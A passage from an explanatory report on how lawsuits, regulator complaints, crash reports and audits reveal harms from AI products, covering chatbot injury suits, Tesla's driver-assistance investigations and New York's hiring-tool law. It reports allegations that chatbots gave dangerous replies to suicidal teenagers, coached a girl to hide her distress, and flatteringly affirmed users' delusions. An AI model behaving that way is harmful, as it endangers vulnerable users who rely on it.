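Most of the personal-injury suits against OpenAI in California are now before one San Francisco court as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Combined discovery could let an expert compare dozens of transcripts with OpenAI's records of flags and versions. Moen writes that, as of October 25, 2026, no court had found any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

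Sorting the main facts by the three grades of evidence shows how differently the two sets of cases have developed.

| Fact | Where it came from | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Meta and Google were negligent toward K.G.M. | Jury | Finding, under appeal |
| Supervision had little link to teenagers' attentiveness | Meta's files | Compelled document |
| People felt better after a week without Facebook | Meta's files, as the plaintiffs describe them | Compelled document, disputed method |
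| Character.AI lacked age checks and reporting tools | Garcia's pleading | Allegation, settled |
| ChatGPT gave Raine dangerous replies | His own chat logs | Allegation, with excerpts of the logs |
| OpenAI's system flagged 377 of his messages | The Raines' pleading | Allegation |
| ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations | OpenAI's blog | Voluntary admission, outside the three grades |

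Nearly all the useful evidence in the social media cases came from company files, while nearly all the specific evidence in the chatbot cases has come from the users' side, plus a few things that OpenAI chose to publish. A chat transcript is stronger evidence than a mere allegation, because companies rarely dispute that the words are real. The selection of excerpts and the claim that the words caused the harm remain untested.

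### What the number of suits can't show

The law professor Ed Lee tracks these suits on his blog, Chat GPT Is Eating the World (The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Tort Lawsuit Tracker* (2026)). On November 2, 2025, the blog's *tracker of tort lawsuits v ai companies* (2025) listed six product liability suits, five against Character.AI and Google and one against OpenAI. Five days later the total was 13, with eight against OpenAI (Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Tracker of Tort Lawsuits v. AI companies* (2025)).

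The increase that week came from two groups of lawyers filing seven suits on the same day, not from ChatGPT becoming twice as dangerous. The numbers for October 2026 also need care. Bernard and Hendrix count 13 new suits against OpenAI in two days, but only four describe injuries to particular people. Eight are from the states and share lawyers and long identical passages, and the remaining one is about the collection of children's data.

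The best figure for the scale of the problem came from OpenAI rather than a lawsuit. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI also said that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of a set of test conversations about self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. The remaining 9% can't be used to estimate how many of the 1.2 million receive a bad answer, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty.

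Even a perfect count of suicides among users would not show how much ChatGPT contributed to them. The World Health Organization estimates that about 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, roughly nine in every 100,000. If 800 million ChatGPT users died at that rate, there would be more than 70,000 suicides among them each year even if the product had no effect. A few dozen suits are therefore consistent with a chatbot that raises the risk, lowers it, or does both for different people. To find out which, researchers would have to compare similar people who had used different versions, or none. One transcript can still prove that a model is capable of a dangerous reply, and a developer can start fixing that without knowing how often it happens.

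### Emma Doe and the missing half of the conversation

In early November 2026, a North Carolina family sued Google over their 13-year-old daughter, whom the suit calls Emma. According to Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026), they allege that Gemini, which she reached through Google Search on her school laptop, convinced her that she had major psychological disorders, helped her plan her suicide and coached her to hide her distress. She survived because her father stepped in.

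Her parents had not known that she had access to Gemini. They learned of the danger when the school's monitoring software flagged a document she was writing. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), a page by the family's lawyers, adds that the software was misconfigured and that the parents were warned by a counsellor who had left the school nine months earlier but still received its alerts. An investigator looking for causes would want to know how that happened, but the suit may never establish it because the family's claims are all against Google.

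The family's evidence also differs from the Raines'. People with ordinary Google accounts can retrieve complete transcripts of their conversations with its AI, but the family alleges that Google withholds these from student accounts. The lawyers do have some of Emma's messages, including one in which she asked Gemini how to stop her "addiction of asking ai random questions". They also say that she was exchanging thousands of messages a month by March 2026. But without complete records, an outsider can't check what Gemini replied, how often it suggested that she talk to someone, or whether its answers got worse as the sessions grew longer. An engineer who had read OpenAI's admission about long conversations would ask the same questions.

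The family's theory about the cause depends on which version of the model Emma used. Her heavy use began in December 2025, the month Google released Gemini 3 Flash. The suit cites tests by KORA, an independent research group, in which that model scored 33% lower on safety than its predecessor and handled teenagers' mental health problems appropriately only 7% of the time. If KORA's tests are sound, they are better evidence of a general fault than anything that happened to Emma, because other people can repeat them. But they don't show that the new model wrote the replies she received. A log of which version wrote each reply would show this, and Google presumably has one.

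Google said that it is reviewing the allegations and that it worked with medical experts on features that direct young users to help, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌遭家长起诉* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report. The same week, Google announced that it would turn Gemini off by default in student accounts. But schools that want to keep Google Search must still accept its AI summaries. Emma first encountered the chatbot in Search, so it is unclear whether the change would have protected her.

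Parents in eight states have since asked a federal court in Texas to make Google remove Gemini from its education products. They are not seeking damages. They say more than 150 million students worldwide use Google products at school (Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Schools Lawsuit* (2026)), but that figure covers Google products in general, not Gemini specifically.

### Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission

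Anyone in the United States can complain about a chatbot to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. The FTC stores complaints in a database for investigators but does not resolve individual ones. In October 2025 Caroline Haskins reported in WIRED on 200 complaints mentioning ChatGPT, which the magazine had obtained through a public records request. Most of the complaints, which dated back to ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, were about ordinary matters such as cancelling a subscription, but a handful described severe delusions, paranoia or similar crises. TechCrunch reported at least seven of these.

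This happens to be close to the number of product liability suits that OpenAI faced in early November 2025, which was eight. Both numbers are tiny compared with 1.2 million people a week. One might have expected many more complaints than suits, because a complaint takes minutes and costs nothing. Perhaps few people think of the FTC when a relative becomes delusional, and someone who is delusional is unlikely to report a chatbot that affirms the delusion.

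The complaints did arrive earlier. On March 13, 2025, more than five months before the Raines sued, a woman in Utah told the FTC that ChatGPT was advising her son not to take his prescribed medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous. The other serious complaints followed by August, around when GPT-4o was most flattering. An analyst reading them as they came in could have spotted a new kind of failure and asked the families for transcripts.

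A complaint to a regulator contains much less than a pleading. It is usually a short account in the person's own words, without a transcript or the chatbot's version, and readers often can't tell what the chatbot wrote from what the person understood. The Raines' pleading, by contrast, quotes their son's conversations at length, with dates.

Organisations can submit more substantial complaints. In June 2025 the Consumer Federation of America and other groups asked the FTC to investigate chatbots on Character.AI and Meta's platforms that posed as licensed therapists. The groups had tried the chatbots themselves and included examples, which FTC staff could check by opening the same apps.

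In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character.AI, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions. The agency can issue such orders without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. The orders also asked how the companies measure harm to children, so the answers could include the rates that the seven complaints and eight suits could not provide.

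## What did complaints, mandatory reports and lawsuits each show about Tesla's driver assistance?

Few AI products have left records in as many places as Tesla's driver-assistance software. Owners have complained about it to the car safety regulator NHTSA, Tesla must report serious crashes involving it under a federal order, two federal agencies have investigated it, and injured people have sued. Because these records concern the same family of products, we can compare what each type revealed.

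Tesla's Autopilot steers within a lane and keeps a distance from the car ahead. Full Self-Driving (FSD), a more advanced product, also makes turns and responds to traffic lights. Despite their names, the car industry classifies both as Level 2 systems, meaning that the software helps with steering, braking and acceleration while the driver remains fully responsible. After a crash, Tesla and the driver can usually blame each other.

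### From a report to a recall

Anyone can complain to NHTSA online for free. Most complaints are short accounts in the owner's own words, and the agency publishes them without names. They don't have to involve a crash, so they can include near misses. But an owner who describes a sudden stop can't see what the software detected, correctly or not.

In 2021 NHTSA issued its Standing General Order, which requires companies to report crashes in which an automated or driver-assistance system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. For Level 2 systems, companies must report only the more serious crashes, such as those that kill someone or set off an airbag. Because of the 30-second window, a company can't leave out a crash because the software switched itself off just before impact, but the reports also include crashes that the software did nothing to cause.

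Tesla had reported more than 2,300 crashes under the order by August 2025, but this does not show that its software is more dangerous than a rival's. Many Teslas send crash data to the company automatically, while another carmaker may hear of a crash only if the owner gets in touch. The reports also don't include how many miles people drove with the software on.

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation looks for patterns in the complaints and crash reports. If it finds one, it can open a preliminary evaluation and ask the manufacturer for records. The next stage is an engineering analysis, a closer study of the suspected defect that the agency needs before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, 2026). Tesla can carry out many recalls by sending new software to the cars. NHTSA also examines some individual crashes in detail, and has opened nearly 50 of these special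 investigations into Teslas since 2016 (The Straits Times, *Tesla crash under investigation in US*, 2026).

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a separate agency that investigates a small number of crashes to determine their probable cause and recommend changes. It can't fine a company or order a recall, and federal law bars the use of its conclusions about the cause in lawsuits for damages.

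### What drivers could and could not notice

By February 2022, hundreds of Tesla owners had told NHTSA that their cars had braked suddenly for no apparent reason. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) records that the agency opened a preliminary evaluation based on 354 complaints and no known crashes. Without a crash, Tesla had nothing to report under the order, so of the two sources, only complaints could have revealed the problem.

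Eleven weeks later the count had reached 758, according to a letter from NHTSA (2022) to Tesla. News of the investigation probably explains much of that increase, since owners who had dismissed a false stop now knew that someone was collecting reports.

NHTSA closed the case on June 29, 2026, more than four years after opening it. NHTSA's *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists 1,182 complaints, and Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the probe covered 695,000 cars. That is about one complaint for every 590 cars. The share of cars that braked needlessly could be far higher, because most drivers who experience this do not complain to a regulator.

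Owners consistently described cars that slowed suddenly at higher speeds, with the system on and nothing ahead in the lane. NHTSA closed the case because of a "low demonstrated hazard to drivers", but stated that the closure was not a finding that no defect existed. An incident database should not record it as proof that the software worked properly.

Complaints contributed nothing to a more serious case. In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating whether FSD could cope with sun glare, fog and airborne dust, after Tesla reported four crashes under the crash-reporting order. By March 2026 the agency had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) attributes two to reports from the manufacturer, seven to the order or the media, and none to owners' complaints.

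The difference makes sense because a driver can feel a needless stop but has no way to tell that the software has failed to detect glare obscuring the cameras' view.

This investigation went well beyond the crash reports. FSD relies entirely on cameras, and Tesla had added software to detect when their view was impaired. NHTSA's theory is that this software misses the problem or warns the driver too late. In Tesla's answers, the agency found additional crashes in which FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The theory is useful to engineers because it identifies a particular function and the conditions in which to test it.

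Tesla concluded that a later update to the detection software might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Tesla began developing the update on June 28, 2024, one day after it reported to NHTSA a fatal crash that had happened seven months earlier. The timing suggests that preparing the report prompted the work, though it could be a coincidence.

In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles, with six more incidents to examine. It still did not know when Tesla had sent out the update or which cars had it. As of July, the case had not led to a recall.

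Tesla reported other crashes late, as well as the fatal one. In August 2025 NHTSA (2025) opened an audit of the company's late crash reports. Tesla blamed the delays on a data collection problem that it said it had fixed. It also told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying relevant crashes consistently, which NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting. Mandatory reporting therefore depends on the company recognising its own crashes, even though it doesn't require victims to come forward.

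Complaints and crash reports were most useful together in an investigation that NHTSA opened on October 7, 2025. The agency's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers about 2.9 million vehicles and alleged offences such as driving through red lights. NHTSA started with 44 owner complaints, listed in its *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2025), along with company reports and three press articles.

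*Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ software under investigation for traffic safety violations* reports that the regulator had at least 18 complaints, six crash reports from the company and one media report about red lights alone. Most people who run a red light don't hit anything, so it is unsurprising that complaints outnumbered crash reports.

Several of the incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland. After working with the state police and the local transport authority, NHTSA concluded that the problem might be repeatable, according to a summary reproduced by the Center for Auto Safety. Tesla then took action to address the issue there. An engineer would also want to know what was unusual about the intersection, because others may have the same layout.

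By December NHTSA knew of 62 complaints, 14 reports from Tesla and four media reports, according to Asianet Newsable. The agency asked Tesla how many vehicles had FSD and how many miles they had travelled. Those figures would provide the denominator needed to turn counts of complaints and crash reports into rates.

Mileage figures alone would not show how safe the software is, because highways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. A system that people use mostly on highways will therefore look good compared with the average human driver. In June 2026 Senator Markey's office (2026) wrote to NHTSA that Tesla appeared to be promoting FSD with misleading statistics and that the agency's data had dangerous gaps. Markey is a longstanding critic of Tesla and relied on a Reuters investigation, but the complaint about missing data is consistent with NHTSA's own requests.

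The investigation that led to the biggest recall was about drivers' attention. In June 2022 NHTSA upgraded its inquiry into more than a dozen Teslas that had hit emergency vehicles while using Autopilot (Hawkins, in *The federal government’s Tesla Autopilot investigation is moving into a new phase*). Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 and sent them software with stronger warnings. In April 2024 the agency concluded that Tesla's system had not done enough to keep drivers engaged, as reported in *Tesla’s Autopilot and Full Self-Driving linked to hundreds of crashes*. It also opened an inquiry, still open in October 2025, into whether the new software had fixed the problem.

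### Benavides v. Tesla

A lawsuit over a crash in Florida produced a much fuller account of how one driver used Autopilot. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was a few miles from home in Key Largo, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. His Model S drove through a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The impact pushed the Tahoe into Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, killing her and seriously injuring him.

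Her estate sued Tesla in 2021, and Angulo followed in 2022. Starting in May 2023, their lawyers asked Tesla for the "snapshot", its term for the video and sensor data that a car compiles after a crash and sends to the company. Tesla searched its servers and said it had never received one from McGee's car.

The lawyers were preparing to go to trial without the snapshot. But in August 2024 they got the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol, which had kept them for five years. Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* describes how a hacker known as greentheonly opened a copy of the data. Within minutes he found confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash, along with files marked for deletion.

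Tesla then admitted that it had had the data all along. Its lawyer called the company's handling of the data "clumsy" but denied any impropriety, while the plaintiffs' lawyers thought this handling had to be intentional. A Tesla software engineer testified that someone at the company had probably taken action to delete the copy in its central database.

Judge Beth Bloom of the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida found in the *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) that Tesla had been negligent, but that the evidence did not show it had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy anything. She refused to declare the car defective as a punishment, and instead made Tesla pay the plaintiffs' costs of obtaining and testing the data.

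Some press accounts go further than the judge. Techdirt's *Elon Says Teslas Drive Themselves* (2025) accused Tesla of systematically withholding evidence. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* attributes an October 2025 ruling on "willful" violations to this case, but it appears to have confused two lawsuits. That month, a Florida state judge sanctioned Tesla for withholding documents about vehicle testing in a different fatal crash suit (Bolado, 2025, *Tesla Sanctioned For Withholding Docs In Fatal Crash Case*). An incident database built from news reports could easily repeat the mistake.

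Tesla's innocent explanation is also worrying for safety, because if the company really could not find its best evidence about a fatal crash for more than five years, its engineers could not have learned from that evidence.

The hacker used the data to make a video of what the car had detected. The car picked up a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, but it never alerted McGee to either, and the emergency brakes did not engage. At 62 mph a car covers 91 feet a second, so the first detection came less than two seconds before the impact. Hard braking at that moment might have stopped the car or greatly reduced its speed, but a warning chime would probably have come too late for McGee, whose head was down. The plaintiffs said the radar had picked up the Tahoe from more than 350 feet away, which would have left almost four seconds.

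Tesla thought the video helped its case, because McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching. He agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at that speed.

The most useful evidence for an engineer may be what happened before that day. Autopilot issues a "strikeout" when a driver keeps ignoring its warnings to pay attention. McGee had 23 in the three months he owned the car, according to the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). He would often pull over, shift into Park and back into Drive, and turn Autopilot on again. Tesla's records showed this misuse, but the company did not significantly restrict his use of it.

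This suggests making the lockout last after the driver shifts gears. McGee was unlikely to report his own trick to NHTSA, and a crash report about that evening would not have revealed a three-month habit. The suit also showed that the car let McGee use the steering feature on a two-lane county road, although Tesla's owner's manual described it as only for highways and limited-access roads.

The evidence does not prove that a better Autopilot would have saved Benavides Leon. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone anyway, and other drivers have run the same stop sign without Autopilot. One of the experts never concluded that the emergency brakes should have engaged.

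On August 1, 2025, the jury held McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed roughly $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer, according to Fortune (2025). The percentages don't show whether the missing alert, the weak lockout or the choice of roads mattered most.

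Tesla maintains that the car was not defective and that McGee alone caused the crash. Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026)). Tesla appealed. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, arguing that excessive awards deter useful innovation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also filed a brief supporting Tesla, listed the case as pending in August.

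### The cases that end in private

The public has this evidence partly because the plaintiffs refused to settle. Angulo and the sister of Benavides Leon told Thadani and Siddiqui that they had turned down a confidential settlement from Tesla for "a lot of money" because they wanted people to know what had happened. Before their trial, Tesla had won two cases in court and settled at least four others.

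Tesla settled another lawsuit on confidential terms in September 2026. The family of Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez had sued after he died in California in February 2023, when his Model S hit a fire truck at 70 mph. They argued that Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had led him to trust Autopilot too much, while Tesla said that he had ignored its warnings. Before the settlement, the judge had cleared the way for a jury trial, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death*.

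NHTSA did not need this suit to discover that cars on Autopilot were hitting emergency vehicles, because that failure was already known. A trial might have shown how Tesla's advertising affected the way an owner used the system, which is harder to find in crash reports. Suits that reach a verdict are also an unrepresentative sample, since they leave out everyone who settled with Tesla.

Outsiders may find it harder to repeat what the hacker did. He says that Tesla has tightened access to crash data, and that today he could not extract it from a car that crashed in the same way.

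### The crash in Katy

On June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police that an automated driving system had been on. Less than a week later, the woman's daughter and son-in-law sued him and Tesla, and they repeated his claim in their lawsuit (Stan (2026), in *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*).

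However, the NTSB reported on July 15 that the car's data showed the driver had engaged FSD but then overridden it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was going faster than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit, according to the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026). Tesla had released matching information four days after the crash, and prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter on July 1, as Covering Katy reported. Fortune (2026) wrote that the finding suggested the software was not to blame.

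That is probably right, but the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that the driver told police he had passed out, and that his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". The data show how the pedal was pressed but not whether he was conscious. If he had passed out, an engineer would ask whether the car could have recognised this and ignored the pedal.

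The word "override" can also cover very different actions. Tesla told NPR (2025) that McGee, too, had been overriding the system when he crashed. But he had pressed the accelerator no more than 20%, whereas the Katy driver had pressed it all the way down. Both sides in McGee's case agreed that Autopilot had stayed at least partly engaged. A useful crash record would therefore give the pedal position and list which functions were still active.

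In a similar case in 2021, a Model S hit a tree near Spring, Texas, and people suspected Autopilot. NTSB investigators tested which features they could turn on in a similar car on the same road (NTSB, 2021). They concluded that Autopilot could not have been in use because the street had no lane lines. The car's recorder also showed accelerator movement consistent with a person driving, according to Fortune (2023).

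A researcher counting lawsuits in June 2026 would have listed the Katy crash as a death caused by Tesla's software. A count of crashes with the software in use could still correctly include it, because the driver had engaged FSD, but it would be a mistake to treat the two counts as the same. One crash can also produce a police report, a crash report to NHTSA, a lawsuit and two federal investigations, so a database that doesn't link these records could count a single death five times.

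Allegations can still be useful evidence. The Benavides plaintiffs suspected that Tesla had their data, and they were right despite the company's denials. In Katy, Tesla's early account held up, but the allegation against its software did not. A company's statement about its own crash therefore needs the same label as a plaintiff's until someone else has checked the data. For each claim, a database could record who made it, what evidence they had and when anyone last checked it.

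Two crashes are too few to show how often first accounts are wrong. NHTSA's special crash investigations offer a better sample, although the agency chose those crashes for their importance and not at random. A researcher could compare what drivers, lawyers and Tesla first said about each crash with what the vehicle data later showed.

The scores below are rough judgements of the Tesla cases on the seven tests of incident data. The last row is the least certain.

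| Test | Owner complaints | Crash-order reports | NHTSA investigations | NTSB investigations | Lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Medium: include near misses, but few drivers write | Medium: serious crashes only, some probably missing | Medium: millions of cars, but only suspected defects | Low: very few crashes | Low: usually need a grave injury and a lawyer |
| Representativeness | Low: publicity brings in more | Medium: one rule for all, but companies detect crashes unequally | Medium: combine sources, but inherit their gaps | Low: the agency picks notable crashes | Low: settlements remove many cases |
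| Causal depth | Low: only what the driver noticed | Low: software in use, not software at fault | High: traced crashes to a weak camera check | High: vehicle data and road tests | High: crash video and 23 strikeouts |
| Comparability | Low: free text | Medium: standard form, no mileage | Medium: standard summaries, different questions | Medium: similar methods, few cases | Low: each suit has its own claims |
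| Speed | High: an owner can file the same day | Medium: due within days, but one took seven months | Low: four years on braking | Medium: key data in 26 days, cause later | Low: six years from crash to verdict |
| Availability | High: public without names | Medium: public, with some details withheld | Medium: public summaries, some company data withheld | High: public reports | Medium: open trials, secret settlements |
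| Effect on records | Unclear: no visible change at Tesla | Medium: Tesla says it fixed its data collection | Medium: exposed poor labelling of crashes | Unclear: no visible change at Tesla | Mixed: exposed a failed search, but access may be tighter |

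## Which harms reach neither route, and can statistics correct for the gap?

Tesla's software has left so many records partly because a car crash is hard to miss. The police come, the wreck contains data, and everyone involved knows which car it was. A wrongful rejection by a hiring tool is much easier to overlook. An analyst who counts complaints and lawsuits will find crashes much more easily than wrongful rejections, whichever is more common.

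### From harm to investigation

Several things must happen before an investigator sees a harm. The injured person has to notice it, attribute it to the AI system, and then complain or find a lawyer. The regulator must accept the complaint, or the lawyer must take the case and a judge must let it proceed. Finally, someone has to investigate and obtain the company's records. People drop out at every step, so the harms that investigators see are a selected sample.

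In an invented example, a screening tool wrongly rejects 10,000 qualified applicants in a year. A fifth of them, 2,000 people, notice something odd, such as a rejection that arrives in the middle of the night. A quarter of those, 500 people, blame the software rather than a recruiter or the job market. If 5% of the 500 complain to the regulator and 1% sue instead, there are 25 complaints and five lawsuits. If the regulator investigates one complaint in five, the 10,000 wrongful rejections lead to five investigations.

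An analyst who has only the 25 complaints can't work back to the 10,000, because very different numbers of harmed people can produce the same count. If the tool had harmed 1,000 people, half of them noticed, half of those blamed the software and 10% of those complained, the regulator would still receive 25 complaints. It would also receive 25 if the tool had harmed 100,000 people, 5% of them noticed, 10% of those blamed the software and 5% of those complained.

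Trends in complaint numbers are no more reliable. If the vendor repairs half the fault, the tool wrongly rejects 5,000 people the next year. But if a new law also makes employers tell applicants about the software, and the share of suspicious applicants who blame it rises from 25% to 75%, the regulator receives about 38 complaints, which is 50% more than the year before even though the harm has fallen by half.

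People who complain probably also have more free time than those who don't, and are more likely to know that the regulator exists and to feel comfortable writing to it. Someone applying for 20 jobs a week in a second language may be harmed more often but complain less. Some complaints come from people the tool treated correctly. An unqualified applicant may sincerely blame the software for a fair rejection, and a regulator usually can't tell from a one-paragraph account whether the rejection was fair.

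### New York City's hiring-tool law

New York City's Local Law 144 should help applicants with the first two steps. The law, which the city began to enforce on July 5, 2023, bars employers from using certain automated tools to hire or promote people unless an independent auditor has tested the tools for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tools. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and can fine employers up to $1,500 per violation per day.

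The New York State Comptroller's office, which audits public bodies, examined the department's work from July 2023 through June 2025. Its December 2025 report called the enforcement "ineffective". The department had received two complaints about hiring tools in those two years, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

Two complaints in a city of more than eight million people could mean that employers were obeying the law, or that complaints were not getting through. The state auditors tested the second possibility by making 12 calls to 311, the city's general information line. Operators directed only three callers to the right department. They sent eight to the state's labor department and told one to take the complaint to the employer. RiskTemplate sells compliance documents and benefits when enforcement looks imminent, but DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s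 AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) also reports that 75% of the test calls were misdirected.

Twelve calls are a small sample, and the true share of misdirected calls could plausibly range from about 43% to 95%. But misdirected calls can't explain most of the missing complaints. If both complaints came by phone and operators misdirected three out of four callers, only about eight people tried to complain. Even if operators misdirected 95%, only about 40 people tried. Nearly everyone whom a hiring tool had wronged must have dropped out before calling.

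The department also had no good way to find out what it was missing. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city's system did not record most of the test calls as complaints about hiring tools, and that the online instructions did not explain how to file such a complaint.

The auditors then rechecked 32 companies in which the department's staff had found only one problem. They identified 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who did them, the data and methods, and whether the companies had posted the results properly. According to DLA Piper, city staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

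These 17 suspicions are unconfirmed, and the department declined to investigate all of them fully. They also can't support an estimate for the whole city, because the department took the 32 companies from lists of employers with public bias audits, published by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. An employer that had ignored the law completely would not have been on those lists.

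In June 2025 the department's commissioner told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, that the previous administration had given it no new resources for the law, and that it had not received a significant number of complaints (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

After the audit, the department agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions, better training and a central record of complaints. However, Timko and Schmidt report that the department saw no evidence of widespread violations, and that it refused to research why so few people complained or to set up another way to find violations. An agency with little money can reasonably start with the complaints it has. But if it depends on complaints and does not study why they are rare, it can't tell whether there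 are few violations or people just aren't reporting them.

According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the department has taken a more aggressive approach since Sam Levine became commissioner early in 2026, with more staff and a new division for research and data analysis. Algorithmic decision-making is among Levine's early priorities.

### Why applicants could not know

On its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection invites people to report an employer that used a tool without, for example, the required bias audit. An applicant can do this only if they know the employer used a tool.

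The law's notices were supposed to tell applicants, but few employers posted any. *Null Compliance* (2024) found published audits from 18 of 391 employers and notices from 13. Consumer Reports' *New Research* gives similar proportions for 267 employers, of which 14 had posted audits and 12 had posted notices.

A missing notice does not prove that the employer broke the law. The employer may not use such a tool, or may use one that the law does not cover. The city's rules apply only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it override human judgement. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one consideration among several can decide for itself that it is exempt. An outsider looking at the website can't tell whether the employer is exempt, has no tool, or is hiding one. The researchers could therefore count missing notices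 but not calculate how often employers broke the law.

The audits that employers did publish are also a selected sample. Most showed tools that passed the EEOC's rule of thumb, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If a tool advances 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio is 70% and the tool fails. The researchers cited forthcoming work suggesting that many tools fail, and suspected that employers withhold bad results. As Consumer Reports explains, a company's lawyers may think it safer to break the city's law than to publish evidence that rejected applicants could use in a discrimination suit.

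By September 2024, a crowd-sourced tracker had found 25 companies that had posted audits, two of which had since removed them, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*. The city had received no complaints by then. The journalist Hilke Schellmann told the news service job-seekers get a rejection, hear nothing or reach the next round, and "you don't know why".

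Even full compliance would have left some people out, because the bias audits have to compare applicants by sex, race and ethnicity, but not by age or disability. The tool that rejected the woman whose score fell because of her cancer treatment could still have had a flawless audit. An older applicant such as Derek Mobley would have learned nothing about his age claim from such an audit.

The Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) warns employers that violations of the law often come to light only through structured reviews, not individual complaints. The New York audit supports this.

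### Which harms are worth a lawsuit

People who know that software harmed them may still be unable to find a lawyer. Most Americans can't pay one by the hour to sue a technology company, so they look for one who will work on contingency. The lawyer takes a share of any award, often about a third, and gets nothing if the client loses.

Suppose a lawsuit over an AI product would cost the lawyer $300,000 in working time and expert fees, and has a 40% chance of success. A lawyer paid a third of any award would need an award of $2.25 million to break even on average, because the fee would be $750,000 and 40% of that is $300,000. The family of someone who died may have a claim that large, but a person who lost three months' wages does not, however clear the evidence.

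Discrimination law reduces this problem by letting judges order a losing employer to pay the winner's lawyers. But it also limits what the applicant can win. For disability and sex discrimination, federal law caps the combined damages for suffering and punishment at $300,000, even against the largest employers. A claim over a biased algorithm would most likely be for disparate impact, where she can't recover such damages at all and would mostly be seeking lost pay. One person's claim is therefore rarely worth much to a lawyer.

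Small claims also tend to go to courts where little evidence is disclosed. To bring a state-law claim in federal court against a company from another state, a person generally must seek more than $75,000. Federal discrimination claims have no such minimum. Smaller disputes go to state courts, and the smallest go to small-claims courts, which usually allow little or no pre-trial discovery. Someone who lost $2,000 by following a chatbot's advice might recover the money there without the company disclosing any logs.

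Group suits can make small harms worth a lawyer's time. If 100,000 people each lost $500, their combined claim is $50 million. Companies often prevent such suits by putting an arbitration clause in their terms of service or employment documents. The customer or worker agrees to take any dispute to a private arbitrator, and usually gives up the right to bring a claim as part of a group. The US Supreme Court upheld these waivers for consumers in 2011 and for employees in 2018.

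Arbitration can be quicker and cheaper than a lawsuit, which matters to someone with a modest claim. But arbitrators usually allow less discovery than judges do, and outsiders can rarely attend the hearings or read the file. If 50 customers separately arbitrated over the same fault, a safety researcher might never hear about any of the cases.

An arbitration clause generally covers only people who agreed to it. Naibel Benavides Leon had not bought the Tesla that killed her, so her family had signed nothing that could keep them out of court. These clauses also do not stop anyone from complaining to a regulator, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that the EEOC can sue an employer even if the worker agreed to arbitrate. In markets where nearly every customer has accepted such a clause, regulators may therefore be the only ones who can obtain records about a fault that costs each person little.

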